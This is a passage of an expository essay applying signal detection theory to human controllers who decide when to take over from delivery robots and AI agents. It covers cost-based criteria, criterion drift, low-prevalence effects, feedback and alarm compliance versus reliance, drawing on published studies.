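If a missed failure costs 19 times as much as a needless takeover, the costs exactly offset the rarity of failures, so β* = 1 and c* = 0. The original example used this criterion (H = 0.84, F = 0.16), so its low takeover precision results from the best available policy under these costs. If a needless takeover costs one unit, the total cost is about 300, compared with about 650 at the equal-cost criterion and 950 if the supervisor always or never takes over.

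The best criterion also depends on sensitivity. With equal costs and d' = 1, c* rises to 2.94, and a supervisor using this criterion would catch fewer than one failure in 100, because evidence this weak rarely outweighs odds of 19 to 1. When β* is below 1, low sensitivity instead pushes the best policy toward taking over every time.

### Whose costs count

Maniscalco and colleagues argue that a criterion is optimal only for a stated goal. For supervisors, it also matters whose goal it is, because they bear private costs. Taking over requires effort, which a tired controller may be reluctant to spend. Stepping in when nothing was wrong can be embarrassing. Missing a failure can end a career or go unnoticed. Korkmaz and Bıyık's model of intervention includes one of these costs, the effort of stepping in.

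Douer and Meyer note that the values in the formula may be those of the human operator, the system's designers or the organisation that deploys it, and these may differ. They also mention "moral crumple zones", people who bear moral and legal responsibility for an automated system's failure even if they had little power to prevent it. Such people have a strong personal reason to take over early.

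The table below compares three supervisors with d' = 2. A missed failure always costs the company 19 times as much as a needless takeover, but the supervisors weigh the two errors differently, and each uses the best criterion for his or her own weighting.

| Cost of a miss to the supervisor, in needless takeovers | c | Needed takeovers | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | Cost to the company |
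|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.47 | 16 | 34 | 6 | about 650 |
| 19 | 0 | 42 | 8 | 151 | about 300 |
| 190 | −1.15 | 49 | 1 | 532 | about 550 |

The supervisor in the top row might find takeovers tiring and never hear about the misses, while the one in the bottom row might expect to be blamed for any accident. Neither is making a mistake by their own standards, so reminding them to be careful is unlikely to help. The company would have to change what it rewards and punishes. Until it does, the supervisors' personal incentives will also influence any robot trained on its takeover log.

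The costs a supervisor personally bears for errors can lead them to override automation that is better at the task. Douer and Meyer calculate how much of the variation in the final decision comes from the human rather than the automation. When the automation has three times the human's sensitivity and both weigh errors alike, the human's share is under 10 percent. If the human's β is more than 10 times larger or smaller than the automation's, the share rises to between 40 and 50 percent. The calculation assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the automation is, so it describes an incentive, not observed behaviour.

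Researchers cannot infer a supervisor's costs from the observed criterion alone, because the criterion also depends on the base rate the supervisor assumes. With a base rate of 5 percent, a supervisor with c = 0 behaves as if misses were 19 times as costly as false alarms. A supervisor who thought that both errors were equally costly and that half of all windows were failing would use the same criterion.

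This ambiguity also affects laboratory results. In *Sensory and decisional components of endogenous attention are dissociable* (2019), observers watched for events at cued and uncued locations. Their criteria implied that they treated false alarms as worse than misses at the cued location, and the reverse at uncued locations. They may have weighed the errors this way, but if events were more common at the cued location, observers who adjusted their criteria too little for that difference would produce the same pattern.

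### Sluggish beta

Experiments in which participants are told the payoffs can measure how far people adjust their criterion. People usually move it in the right direction but not far enough, as Green and Swets described in their 1966 textbook. Human-factors researchers call this "sluggish beta", and psychologists often call it conservatism, meaning that the criterion stays too close to neutral on either side.

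In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked 319 online participants to judge which of two briefly shown squares contained more dots. In the reward conditions, a correct answer could earn three points on one side and one on the other, and a wrong answer earned nothing. The best criterion was about 0.7 away from neutral, but the median participant moved theirs only 0.19 to 0.30, roughly a third of the way.

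In other conditions, participants were told that one side was three times as likely to be correct. This calls for the same β* of 3, but they moved about three-quarters of the way to the optimum. The favoured side was actually correct on only 66 percent of these trials, and relative to the true odds, participants didn't fall short. They received no feedback that could have revealed this, so the odds they were told are the fairer comparison. The shortfall for rewards isn't affected by this gap between stated and actual odds.

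People can respond even less to rewards than this. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, reanalysed an experiment in which correctly identifying a high tone earned four times as much as correctly identifying a low one. The best criterion was −0.4, on a scale where negative values favour answering "high". Participants without symptoms averaged −0.13. Those with low mood or anxiety averaged 0.05, which slightly favoured "low", the lower-paid answer.

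#### Why people adjust too little

One explanation is that people treat rare events as more common than they are. This may contribute when the base rate is extreme, but it can't explain why Zheng and colleagues found the larger shortfall with rewards, because in those conditions the two sides were equally likely and the rewards were displayed on the screen.

W. Todd Maddox and Corey Bohil proposed in 1998 that people want to be accurate as well as to earn rewards, so they settle on a criterion between the one that maximises accuracy and the one that maximises reward. This fits the dot experiment better. The same shift serves both goals when one side is more likely, but when only the rewards differ, the neutral criterion is the most accurate. Zheng and colleagues also give this as the likely reason for the smaller shift.

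A third account is that people learn their criterion from experience. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making* (2025) points out that signal detection theory gives the best criterion but has no rule for how a person arrives at it. In Ido Erev's 1998 model, people try different criteria and gradually favour those that have been rewarded.

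Learning this way is difficult because the payoff is often nearly the same over a wide range of cut-offs. If the two clear tones in the tone experiment are equally common, a listener with d' = 3.5 would increase earnings by only about 0.4 percent by moving from −0.13 to the optimum of −0.4, and by 1.3 percent by moving there from 0.05. Few people would notice such a difference, so they have little reason to keep adjusting. But learning can't be the whole explanation, since the participants in the dot experiment shifted their criteria without any feedback.

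Feedback doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* (2015), people made memory judgments with little or no useful memory to go on, and one kind of error had serious consequences. They could have avoided that error by almost always giving the safe answer. Yet average rates of the critical error were no lower than 25 percent, even when participants received admonishing feedback after each one. A personal financial penalty produced similar results. In a further experiment with no study phase, most participants still relied partly on information they knew was useless. People seem to want to judge each case on its merits, even when the evidence is useless and they should decide based on the consequences of error.

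The explanations can predict opposite mistakes. In the running example with costly misses, a criterion of 0 minimises cost and a criterion of 1.47 maximises accuracy. A supervisor who compromises by going only a third of the way from accuracy to cost ends up close to c = 1, misses 25 failures instead of 8, and costs the company about 500 instead of 300. A supervisor who weighs the costs correctly but believes that the odds against failure are 9 to 1 instead of 19 to 1 sets a criterion of −0.37 and makes about 250 needless takeovers instead of 151. The one-third figure comes from judging dots, so it is only a rough guide to robot supervision. Still, when failures are rare and serious, a supervisor with a sluggish criterion may take over too readily.

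#### Costs in a driving simulator

Few studies directly vary the cost of a takeover. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, which compared driving decisions with different stakes. They first asked 315 people to rate, from −10 to 10, what they would gain or lose by following or rejecting a self-driving car's correct advice.

For a possible collision at an intersection, the average ratings give all four values in the formula. With a real hazard, avoiding averaged 5.57 and failing to avoid averaged −3.96, a difference of 9.53. With no hazard, driving on averaged 2.77 and avoiding averaged 0.25, a difference of 2.52. The ratio of advantages is therefore 2.52/9.53, or 0.26, and a driver with these values should avoid whenever the probability of a hazard exceeds about 21 percent.

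Another 54 people then made such decisions in a simulator, with time to think. The car announced that its advice was right 60, 90 or 99 percent of the time, so when it advised against evasive action, the chance of a hazard was still 40, 10 or 1 percent. The ratings imply that drivers should reject this advice at 60 percent accuracy and accept it at 90 and 99 percent.

The drivers moved in that direction, choosing to avoid less often as accuracy rose and following the car's advice significantly more at 90 percent accuracy than at 60. But they followed the advice less often than it was right, even though always following it would have been best at the two higher accuracies. By Zhang and colleagues' measure, the drivers' choices across all tasks were worth about 15 percent less than the best available.

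They also chose the cautious option more often when avoiding collisions or deciding whether to overtake than when selecting a route. This fits the idea that higher stakes lower the criterion for caution, but the tasks differed in more than their stakes. The ratings came from different people, and pressing a key involves none of the effort of taking the wheel. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but is much weaker evidence of its size.

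When drivers had very little time, they tended to choose the safe action whatever the car advised. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion and see it as a departure from rational choice. Under the detection model, however, it could be rational. A driver with no time to take in the advice has a d' close to zero, and if hazards are present half the time and misses do more harm than false alarms, the best policy is always to take the safe action.

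### When the criterion itself moves

So far we have assumed that the supervisor uses one fixed criterion, whether well or badly placed. The 1971 height-judgment experiment supported this assumption, but people may not hold a criterion steady over hundreds of decisions, especially when nothing on the screen marks where it should be.

If the criterion varies from window to window, the records make the supervisor look less sensitive. Suppose it varies normally around c with standard deviation s, independently of the evidence. The supervisor takes over when the evidence minus this variation exceeds c, so the two variances add:

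H = Φ[(d'/2 − c)/√(1 + s²)]

F = Φ[(−d'/2 − c)/√(1 + s²)]

If a supervisor's criterion varies from one decision to the next with standard deviation s, the standard formula returns d'/√(1 + s²) instead of d'. With d' = 2, c = 0 and s = 0.75, the apparent d' is 1.6. The supervisor makes 39 needed and 201 needless takeovers, compared with 42 and 151 if the criterion were steady. An analyst can't tell from these totals alone whether the supervisor has an unsteady criterion or low sensitivity.

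In *A Bayesian hierarchical model of trial-to-trial fluctuations in decision criterion*, Vloeberghs, Urai and colleagues (2025) use the order of a person's decisions to estimate how their criterion drifts. They assume that the criterion is similar in neighbouring decisions, and model each trial's deviation from the person's usual criterion as a fraction, *a*, of the previous deviation plus a random change. They fitted the model to 20 people who had each completed 2,790 trials of a perceptual task, and found values of *a* between 0.81 and 0.96. At those values, a deviation halves in about 3 to 17 trials.

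This fit doesn't by itself prove that the criterion drifts, because the model attributes any slow change in a person's preference for one answer to the criterion. Vloeberghs and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment with monkeys. Over sessions of several hours, the animals' hit rates and needless-response rates slowly drifted, along with activity in two brain areas. A drifting criterion pushes both rates in the same direction, whereas a loss of sensitivity at a neutral criterion lowers the hit rate and raises the needless-response rate.

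Drift can also make it look as if one decision influences the next. A supervisor whose criterion happens to be low will probably take over several times in quick succession. The low criterion produces all of these takeovers, but someone reading the log might conclude that the first one made the supervisor nervous. In Vloeberghs and colleagues' simulations, standard analyses found that earlier responses influenced later ones even when there was no such influence.

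The noise in a criterion may depend on the criterion's position. In the dot experiment by Zheng and colleagues, measured d' was about 0.1 to 0.3 lower when unequal odds or rewards moved the criterion away from neutral, although the dots were just as easy to tell apart. In three of the four conditions with unequal odds or rewards, participants who shifted further tended to show a larger drop. The individual measurements were unreliable, with at most 150 trials per condition, but the average drop appeared in every condition. Zheng and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which a criterion becomes less steady the further it lies from neutral. If that also holds for supervisors, a company that persuades its controllers to wait for stronger evidence will see their measured sensitivity fall, even if they can spot a stuck robot as well as before.

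## What happens to the criterion when failures become rare

A supervisor's criterion drifts from one decision to the next, but it may also shift over months as the base rate of failures falls. An agent that learns from its takeover log should fail less often. Baemin's controllers now intervene about an eighth as often per delivery as they did at the start. That figure doesn't measure the base rate, but a large fall in the base rate probably explains much of the decline.

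### The best criterion at a tenth of the failure rate

Suppose the agent in the running example improves until only one window in 200 would end in failure, so π falls from 0.05 to 0.005. The supervisor still has d' = 2, and a missed failure still costs 19 times as much as a needless takeover. The odds against failure rise from 19 to 1 to 199 to 1, and the formula for the best criterion gives

β* = 199 × (1/19) ≈ 10.5

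c* = ln 10.5/2 ≈ 1.17

The improvement raises c* from 0 to about 1.17, so H falls from 0.84 to Φ(1 − 1.17), about 0.43, and F falls from 0.16 to about 0.015. A supervisor who uses the optimal criterion therefore goes from catching most failures to missing more than half of them. The public still sees fewer failures, because over 10,000 windows the supervisor now misses 28 out of 50, compared with 79 out of 500 before.

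The table shows what other criteria would cost over 10,000 windows at the new base rate, with a needless takeover costing one unit.

| Supervisor's response to the lower base rate | c | Needed takeovers | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old criterion | 0 | 42 | 8 | 1,579 | about 1,730 |
| Moves three-quarters of the way | 0.88 | 27 | 23 | 299 | about 730 |
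| Moves to the best criterion | 1.17 | 22 | 28 | 148 | about 690 |
| Overshoots | 2 | 8 | 42 | 13 | about 810 |
| Never takes over | – | 0 | 50 | 0 | 950 |

When failures become rare, a supervisor who keeps the same criterion for taking over costs the company more than having no supervisor. A supervisor who raises the criterion too far costs it much less, despite missing more failures than with any other response except never taking over.

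These figures hold d' at 2, which may be optimistic because engineers tend to fix the most obvious failures first, and the remaining ones may be harder to spot. If d' also fell to 1, c* would be 2.35 and the best policy would catch only about 3 percent of failures.

### Rare targets and missed targets

People become stricter when targets are rare, at least when they search images. Psychologists call the resulting rise in misses the low-prevalence effect, "prevalence" meaning the base rate. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported it in 2005. When they cut the share of displays containing a target from 50 to 1 percent, misses rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated X-rays of luggage for guns and knives. Misses again rose considerably when prevalence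 fell from 50 to 2 percent, mainly because people wanted more evidence before calling something a weapon.

Targets can be even rarer in real screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives a rate of three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened in North America, close to the π of 0.005 above.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each comparing a prevalence of 1 to 30 percent with one near 50 percent. At low prevalence, the criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, measured by the spread among participants rather than in units of c. Sensitivity did not change reliably. Larger drops in prevalence went with larger criterion shifts, and professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The average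 is probably too high, because shifts were larger in smaller studies, a common sign of publication bias. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

Missing more targets at low prevalence is not necessarily a mistake. If the searchers in the 2005 study were neutral at 50 percent prevalence, their 7 percent miss rate implies a d' of about 3. Someone with that d' who cared only about accuracy would miss about half the targets at 1 percent prevalence. The observed 30 percent suggests that the searchers adjusted less than that, like the participants in payoff experiments who adjusted too little. The low-prevalence effect is harmful in screening because missing a weapon or tumour does far more harm than taking a second look.

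Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that people who rarely find anything give up searching sooner, as well as adopting a stricter criterion. A controller glancing at each of 20 feeds could also look away sooner, which would lower d' because the controller would gather less evidence.

People also seem to respond to how rare each kind of target is. In an airport-screening game, players found 27 percent of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, but 92 percent of those that appeared more than 1 percent of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The items also differed in appearance, so frequency may not explain the whole difference. Still, the finding may matter for automation, because a robot that fails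 in one window out of 200 may do so in a dozen different ways, each of which its controller sees a few times a year.

### Rare threats and wider definitions

Another series of experiments found the opposite shift. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018), 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. They judged whether each dot was blue, without feedback. For one group, half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell from 50 percent in the first 200 trials to 6 percent from trial 351 onward. By the end, the second group was calling in-between dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers hadn't changed.

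The same thing happened with more complicated judgments. In a study of 48 students, those who saw threatening faces become rare began to see neutral faces as threats, while the others' judgments held steady. In another study, participants vetted 240 research proposals, and those who met fewer unethical ones over time began to reject more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. Telling people that blue dots would become less common didn't prevent it, and neither did asking them to be consistent and offering $10 to the five most consistent. Levari and colleagues give no miss or false-positive rates, because there is no correct answer to whether a bluish-purple dot is blue.

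One explanation is that people judge a thing partly by its rank among the things they have recently seen. A robot's three-second hesitation at a curb looks fine in a week of collisions and breakdowns, but after a month of smooth trips, the same hesitation may be the worst thing the controller has seen all day. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, support this account with a 2022 experiment by Levari, in which the effect shrank or vanished when the range of the rare category expanded enough to keep ambiguous items in the same relative position.

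The change may therefore lie partly in how things look to people rather than in where they set the boundary between categories. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the mix of colours also altered how similar people judged the colours to be, even when they didn't have to sort them into categories. An analyst who measured c against fixed categories would see a lower criterion in either case.

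The colour effect has replicated well, but the evidence for a similar effect in social judgments is weaker. In 2024 Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated a study of whether women call more bodies overweight as thin bodies become common. With 201 participants, it found no significant effect. Its investigators blame the design they copied, which rarely showed the most ambiguous bodies, and they don't treat the result as strong evidence against the effect.

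### Why feedback matters

Levari and Wolfe then worked together on the contradiction. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged coloured dots in two runs of 600 trials. In each run, the share of blue dots dropped without notice from 50 to 10 percent after 200 trials. In one run participants learned after every answer whether it was right, and in the other they received no feedback.

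Once blue dots became rare, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't. Sensitivity stayed largely the same in both runs. A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who started with the feedback run didn't loosen their criterion in the run without it. They seem to have carried over the strict criterion they had just learned.

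Lyu and colleagues suggest that feedback changes what people monitor. Without feedback, people can notice only that they are saying "blue" less often, so they may suspect that they have become too strict and compensate by saying it more readily. With feedback, they can see their errors, and when targets are rare most errors are false positives, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". The experiments didn't test this explanation directly.

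If this explanation is right, supervisors should feel little pressure to compensate when failures become rarer. With c = 0 and d' = 2, a supervisor takes over in 19 percent of windows when π is 0.05 and in 16 percent when π is 0.005. The rate changes little because most takeovers are needless at either base rate. To restore the old rate, the supervisor would have to lower the criterion only to about −0.12. In the dot experiments, prevalence dropped from 50 to 6 percent, which would cut the same person's "yes" answers from 50 to 20 percent, a much more noticeable change.

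Later studies support half of the pattern. People reliably become stricter with feedback, but they often don't shift at all without it. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, studied experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues, both groups became stricter with feedback and neither shifted significantly without it. They describe the same result in a study of road hazards by Song and Wolfe. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that the criterion loosened slightly without feedback, but the change was not statistically significant. People may widen a category only when they feel free to redefine it, as they do with "blue".

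People can also become strict without ongoing feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students looked for the same kind of cancerous cells. The experimenters announced that 10 percent of the cells would be cancerous and gave no feedback after practice. The students missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells. Levari and colleagues' participants had also heard that blue dots would become rarer, but they got no figure and had never practised with feedback. Perhaps the criterion depends on whether people learn the base rate and believe that their answers can be wrong.

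Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment that comes closer to supervision, because it gave people feedback on only some of their decisions. On a medical labelling platform, 290 users judged cell images for prize money. They received feedback on a third of the images. Of the other two-thirds, 20 percent were cancerous in every condition. When 20 percent of the feedback images were also cancerous, users missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the images without feedback and wrongly flagged 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, misses fell and wrong flags rose, bringing the two rates much closer together. The criterion shifted with the share of cancerous cells in the feedback images, even though that share stayed the same in the other images.

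A company could use this to keep a supervisor's criterion from shifting, for example by staging failures and telling the supervisor afterwards which ones were real. But it would have to consider costs when choosing the mix. Feedback that returns the supervisor to a neutral criterion would help if misses were costly enough. In the running example, it would produce the top row of the table, at a cost of about 1,730.

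### What a takeover supervisor gets to see

A human controller of delivery robots gets feedback on decisions not to intervene, but almost none on takeovers. If the controller waits, the robot either moves off or stays stuck until someone complains. After a takeover, the controller usually can't tell what the robot would have done.

This kind of feedback hides the errors that made people stricter in the laboratory. With the old criterion and the new base rate, the supervisor makes 1,579 needless takeovers and 8 misses in 10,000 windows, but sees only the misses. If people correct for the errors they can see, the supervisor is likely to keep the old criterion or lower it further. Experiments with misleading feedback support this. Caruso and colleagues report that in a 2012 study by Schwark and colleagues, searchers loosened their criteria after being told that some of their correct "no target"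 answers had been misses. When Kunar and colleagues exaggerated the number of misses in a mammography task, participants became too ready to report cancer.

The opposite prediction is also defensible. Caruso and colleagues think that feedback makes searchers strict because it keeps confirming that there was nothing to find. A takeover supervisor often gets the same confirmation, since nearly every window without an intervention ends well. In their meta-analysis, feedback after each trial enlarged the shift, but summaries after a block of trials didn't. The evidence on summaries came from a single publication. A controller who sees a robot move off after a few seconds gets something very like trial-by-trial feedback.

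Which influence is stronger probably depends on how long people remember a miss. At c = 0 the supervisor would see one about every 1,250 windows, and more often as the criterion rose. In the coding-agent experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, a single task completed correctly seemed to undo the alertness prompted by a visible failure. In their preliminary interviews with 12 regular AI users, one recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it", and another described checking the system's work at first, then letting it run once it seemed to be doing well. If alertness fades this quickly, the criterion of people supervising an improving agent should become stricter over long uneventful stretches and briefly looser after each visible miss. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the comparison was small and the agent's code was defective in two tasks out of three.

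Nobody appears to have tested these predictions with automation whose failure rate falls over time. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes an "automation conundrum", in which supervisors become less likely to notice trouble and step in effectively as automation becomes more reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. But a catch rate alone can't show whether the supervisors had a stricter criterion or were paying less attention.

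Road hazard detection is the nearest comparison outside automation. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* reports five experiments, each with 16 people, who watched a third of a second of road video and said whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. Four of the experiments compared hazard rates of 50 and 4 percent, and the fifth compared 10 and 1 percent. People missed more hazards, even very dangerous ones, when hazards were rare. But these viewers had no vehicle to take over, and a wrong "hazard" answer had no consequence comparable to a needless stop.

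In a direct test, experimenters would lower an agent's failure rate from 5 to 0.5 percent while keeping its failures equally easy to see. Some supervisors would learn about all their errors, some only about missed failures, and some about none. At the lower rate, each supervisor would face only about five failures per 1,000 windows, too few to estimate the hit rate (H) well. But the other 995 or so windows would be enough to measure the false-alarm rate (F) accurately and see whether supervisors were becoming more or less ready to take over.

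## How alarms move the criterion

An alarm can change the best criterion for a robot fleet's controller in a second, while the robots may take months to improve enough to change it. When a delivery robot signals that it is stuck, the controller can use that signal as well as the camera picture.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement as two detectors in series. The first is the alarm, which has its own sensitivity and cut-off and reduces everything its sensors pick up to sound or silence. The supervisor then combines that output with what he or she can see, and decides. Sorkin and Woods assumed that the noise in the two channels is partly correlated. This is realistic, because fog on a robot's lens can cause errors both in the software that checks for trouble and in the judgement of the controller who looks at the picture. The calculations below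 treat the two sets of errors as independent, so they probably overstate how well the alarm and supervisor perform together.

### The contingent criterion

In Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent-criterion model, the supervisor should use a low criterion when the alarm sounds and a high one when it is silent. Both follow from the cost formula for the best criterion. Douer and Meyer (2019) explain in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that the supervisor only has to replace the base rate with the probability of failure given an alarm, or given silence.

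Let H_A be the probability that the alarm sounds in a failing window, and F_A the probability that it sounds in a sound one. By Bayes' rule, an alarm multiplies the odds of failure by H_A/F_A, and silence multiplies them by (1 − H_A)/(1 − F_A). If β* is the best criterion without an alarm, then

β*(alarm) = β* × F_A/H_A

β*(silence) = β* × (1 − F_A)/(1 − H_A)

Suppose the supervisor in the running example, with d' = 2 and 50 failing windows in 1,000, gets an alarm with H_A = 0.9 and F_A = 0.1. A missed failure is still 19 times as bad as a needless takeover, so β* is 1 without the alarm. With the alarm, β* is 1/9 when it sounds and 9 when it is silent. Dividing the natural logarithms of these last two values by d' gives criteria of −1.10 and 1.10.

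| | Failing windows | Sound windows | Chance of failure | Best c | Takes over if failing | Takes over if sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm sounds** | 45 | 95 | 32% | −1.10 | 98% | 54% |
| **Alarm is silent** | 5 | 855 | 0.6% | 1.10 | 46% | 2% |

The next table compares this policy with some alternatives. The figures are averages per 1,000 windows, and a needless takeover costs one unit.

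| Supervisor's policy | Needed takeovers | Missed failures | Needless takeovers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the alarm | 42.1 | 7.9 | 150.7 | 301 |
| Takes over exactly when the alarm sounds | 45.0 | 5.0 | 95.0 | 190 |
| Moves the criterion half as far as is best | 45.6 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 166 |
| Moves the criterion as far as is best | 46.5 | 3.5 | 66.6 | 133 |

A supervisor who moves the criterion only halfway still gets about four-fifths of the available saving. A supervisor with lower sensitivity should move it further, because the shift is ln 9 divided by d'. With d' = 1, the criteria would be −2.20 and 2.20, and the supervisor would take over after about 95 percent of false alarms, which is close to obeying every alarm.

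The supervisor's own ability to tell failing windows from sound ones stays at d' = 2 whether or not the alarm sounds. But an analyst who pools all the windows will find H = 0.93 and F = 0.07, which gives a d' of 2.95. The estimate rises because the alarm's shifts in the criterion tend to follow the true state of the windows, whereas random drift in the criterion would lower it. If the takeover log doesn't record the alarms, the analyst will attribute the combined sensitivity of the supervisor and the alarm to the supervisor alone.

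The alarm's designer also chooses a cut-off. Sorkin and Woods found that the usual practice of setting the alarm to perform as well as possible by itself does not give the best performance for the alarm and human together. To see why, suppose that in our example both kinds of error are equally bad, so only their total matters. By itself, this alarm does best with a strict cut-off at which it goes off in 28 of the 50 failing windows and 7 of the 950 sound ones, for about 30 errors. A supervisor who applies the contingent rule reduces the total to 24. If the designer loosens the cut-off so that the alarm goes off in 36 failing windows and 23 sound ones, the alarm alone makes 37 errors, but the alarm and supervisor together make only 22. The supervisor can dismiss many of the extra false alarms after looking at the camera, but would rarely have caught the extra failures if the alarm had stayed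 silent, because the supervisor's best criterion is then very strict.

### Why most alarms are false

The alarm in the main example is correct in 90 percent of failing windows and 90 percent of sound ones, yet 95 of its 140 alarms are false. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, described the same problem in cars. Engineers had built sensitive collision warnings with low false-alarm rates, but collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of the warnings would precede one.

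The problem gets worse as the automation improves. If the base rate of failures falls to 0.005, the same alarm gives 45 true alarms and 995 false ones in 10,000 windows, so only 4 percent are true. Even an alarm with a hit rate of 99 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would give about two false alarms for every true one. To make half the alarms true while still catching 90 percent of failures, engineers would need a false-alarm rate below half a percent, which requires a d' of about 3.9.

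Some alarms in service perform far worse. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 alerts of impending conflicts between aircraft, issued over 11 months by a West African control system, and classified 313 as false. Technical faults contributed to these false alerts, so the rarity of real conflicts only partly explains them.

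At the lower base rate, the best criterion after the same alarm rises from −1.10 to about 0.08, and without an alarm it rises to 2.27. The ideal supervisor then takes over after 17 percent of alarms, down from 68 percent. So a controller who does not take over after five out of six alarms may be minimising the company's costs, provided they look at the robot each time.

### Compliance and reliance

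In papers of 2001 and 2004, the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. In the detection model, compliance appears as a drop in the criterion after an alarm, and reliance as a rise during silence. For the ideal supervisor in the main example, each shift is 1.10.

False alarms are a reason to comply less, because they lower the share of alarms that are true. They barely change the chance of failure during silence, which would rise only from 0.58 to 0.65 percent if F_A doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example. Missed failures are a reason to rely less. An ideal supervisor would therefore treat the two kinds of error nearly separately, but researchers disagree about whether real supervisors do.

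An early experiment by Dixon and Wickens, described in Schuler's *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), suggested that false alarms and misses have relatively independent effects. Participants flew simulated missions while an aid watched the system gauges for them. There were 10 system failures, and the faulty aids made either five false alarms or five misses. But five errors are not many, and *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, suggested that frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the raw gauge readings and away from their other tasks. That finding came from eye-tracking in a similar drone simulation.

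Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the reading left a permitted range that they had to work out in their heads. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 half-minute trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. The false-alarm group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The miss group's alarm never sounded wrongly but sounded for only 8 failures. Both faulty alarms were right in 60 percent of trials, and participants knew which kind of error to expect.

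Misses by the alarm did not reduce compliance. After a true alarm, the miss group responded in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm (0.41 seconds). The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds, apparently because they checked the gauge first. The false-alarm group's d' on the gauge task was 2.04, compared with 2.61 in the miss group and 3.03 among people with no aid.

Dixon and colleagues used tracking error on the joystick task, in the seconds before any failure or alarm, to measure reliance. Error averaged roughly 100 to 130 for people with a perfect aid or none, and 182 for the miss group, who had good reason to watch the gauge because their alarm missed some failures. The false-alarm group averaged 243, even though their alarm never missed a failure and they had no such reason to watch the gauge. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms damage both compliance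 and reliance, while misses damage only reliance.

The tracking result could also reflect preparation rather than doubt about the alarm's silence. The false-alarm group heard an alarm in 72 of 80 trials, always within 12 seconds of the start, and each alarm required mental arithmetic, so participants might have read the gauge early to be ready. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation but point out that the group responded more slowly, which would be surprising if they had prepared. However, when the alarm was correctly silent, the false-alarm group agreed with it 92 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent in the perfect-alarm group. Their decisions during silence therefore show no loss of reliance, even though their attention suffered.

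In a 2009 study by Rice, people searched aerial photographs for weapons with aids that were between 55 and 100 percent reliable. Spillover occurred in both directions, with false alarms greatly reducing compliance and slightly reducing reliance, and misses greatly reducing reliance and slightly reducing compliance. In 2011, Rice and McCarley found the one-way pattern again, but it weakened when the aid stopped announcing its false alarms in explicit messages. This fits the idea that false alarms have wider effects than misses partly because people are more likely to notice them.

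Schuler's dissertation gives more support to the view that false alarms and misses have separate effects. Its meta-analysis found that people more often complied without checking as the share of true alarms rose, and more often relied on silence without checking as silence became more trustworthy. In an experiment with five groups of 25, participants learned after each trial whether they had been right, and they adapted to the two kinds of error independently. False alarms are not always the worse error. In a 2007 study by Wickens and Colcombe that Schuler describes, student pilots did better on both the monitoring task and a tracking task with an aid that made four false alarms for every miss than with one that made equal numbers of each.

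On balance, false alarms clearly reduce compliance, and misses clearly reduce reliance. The evidence that false alarms also reduce reliance is better than the evidence that misses reduce compliance, but the effect seems to depend on how noticeable the errors are and what feedback people get.

### Crying wolf

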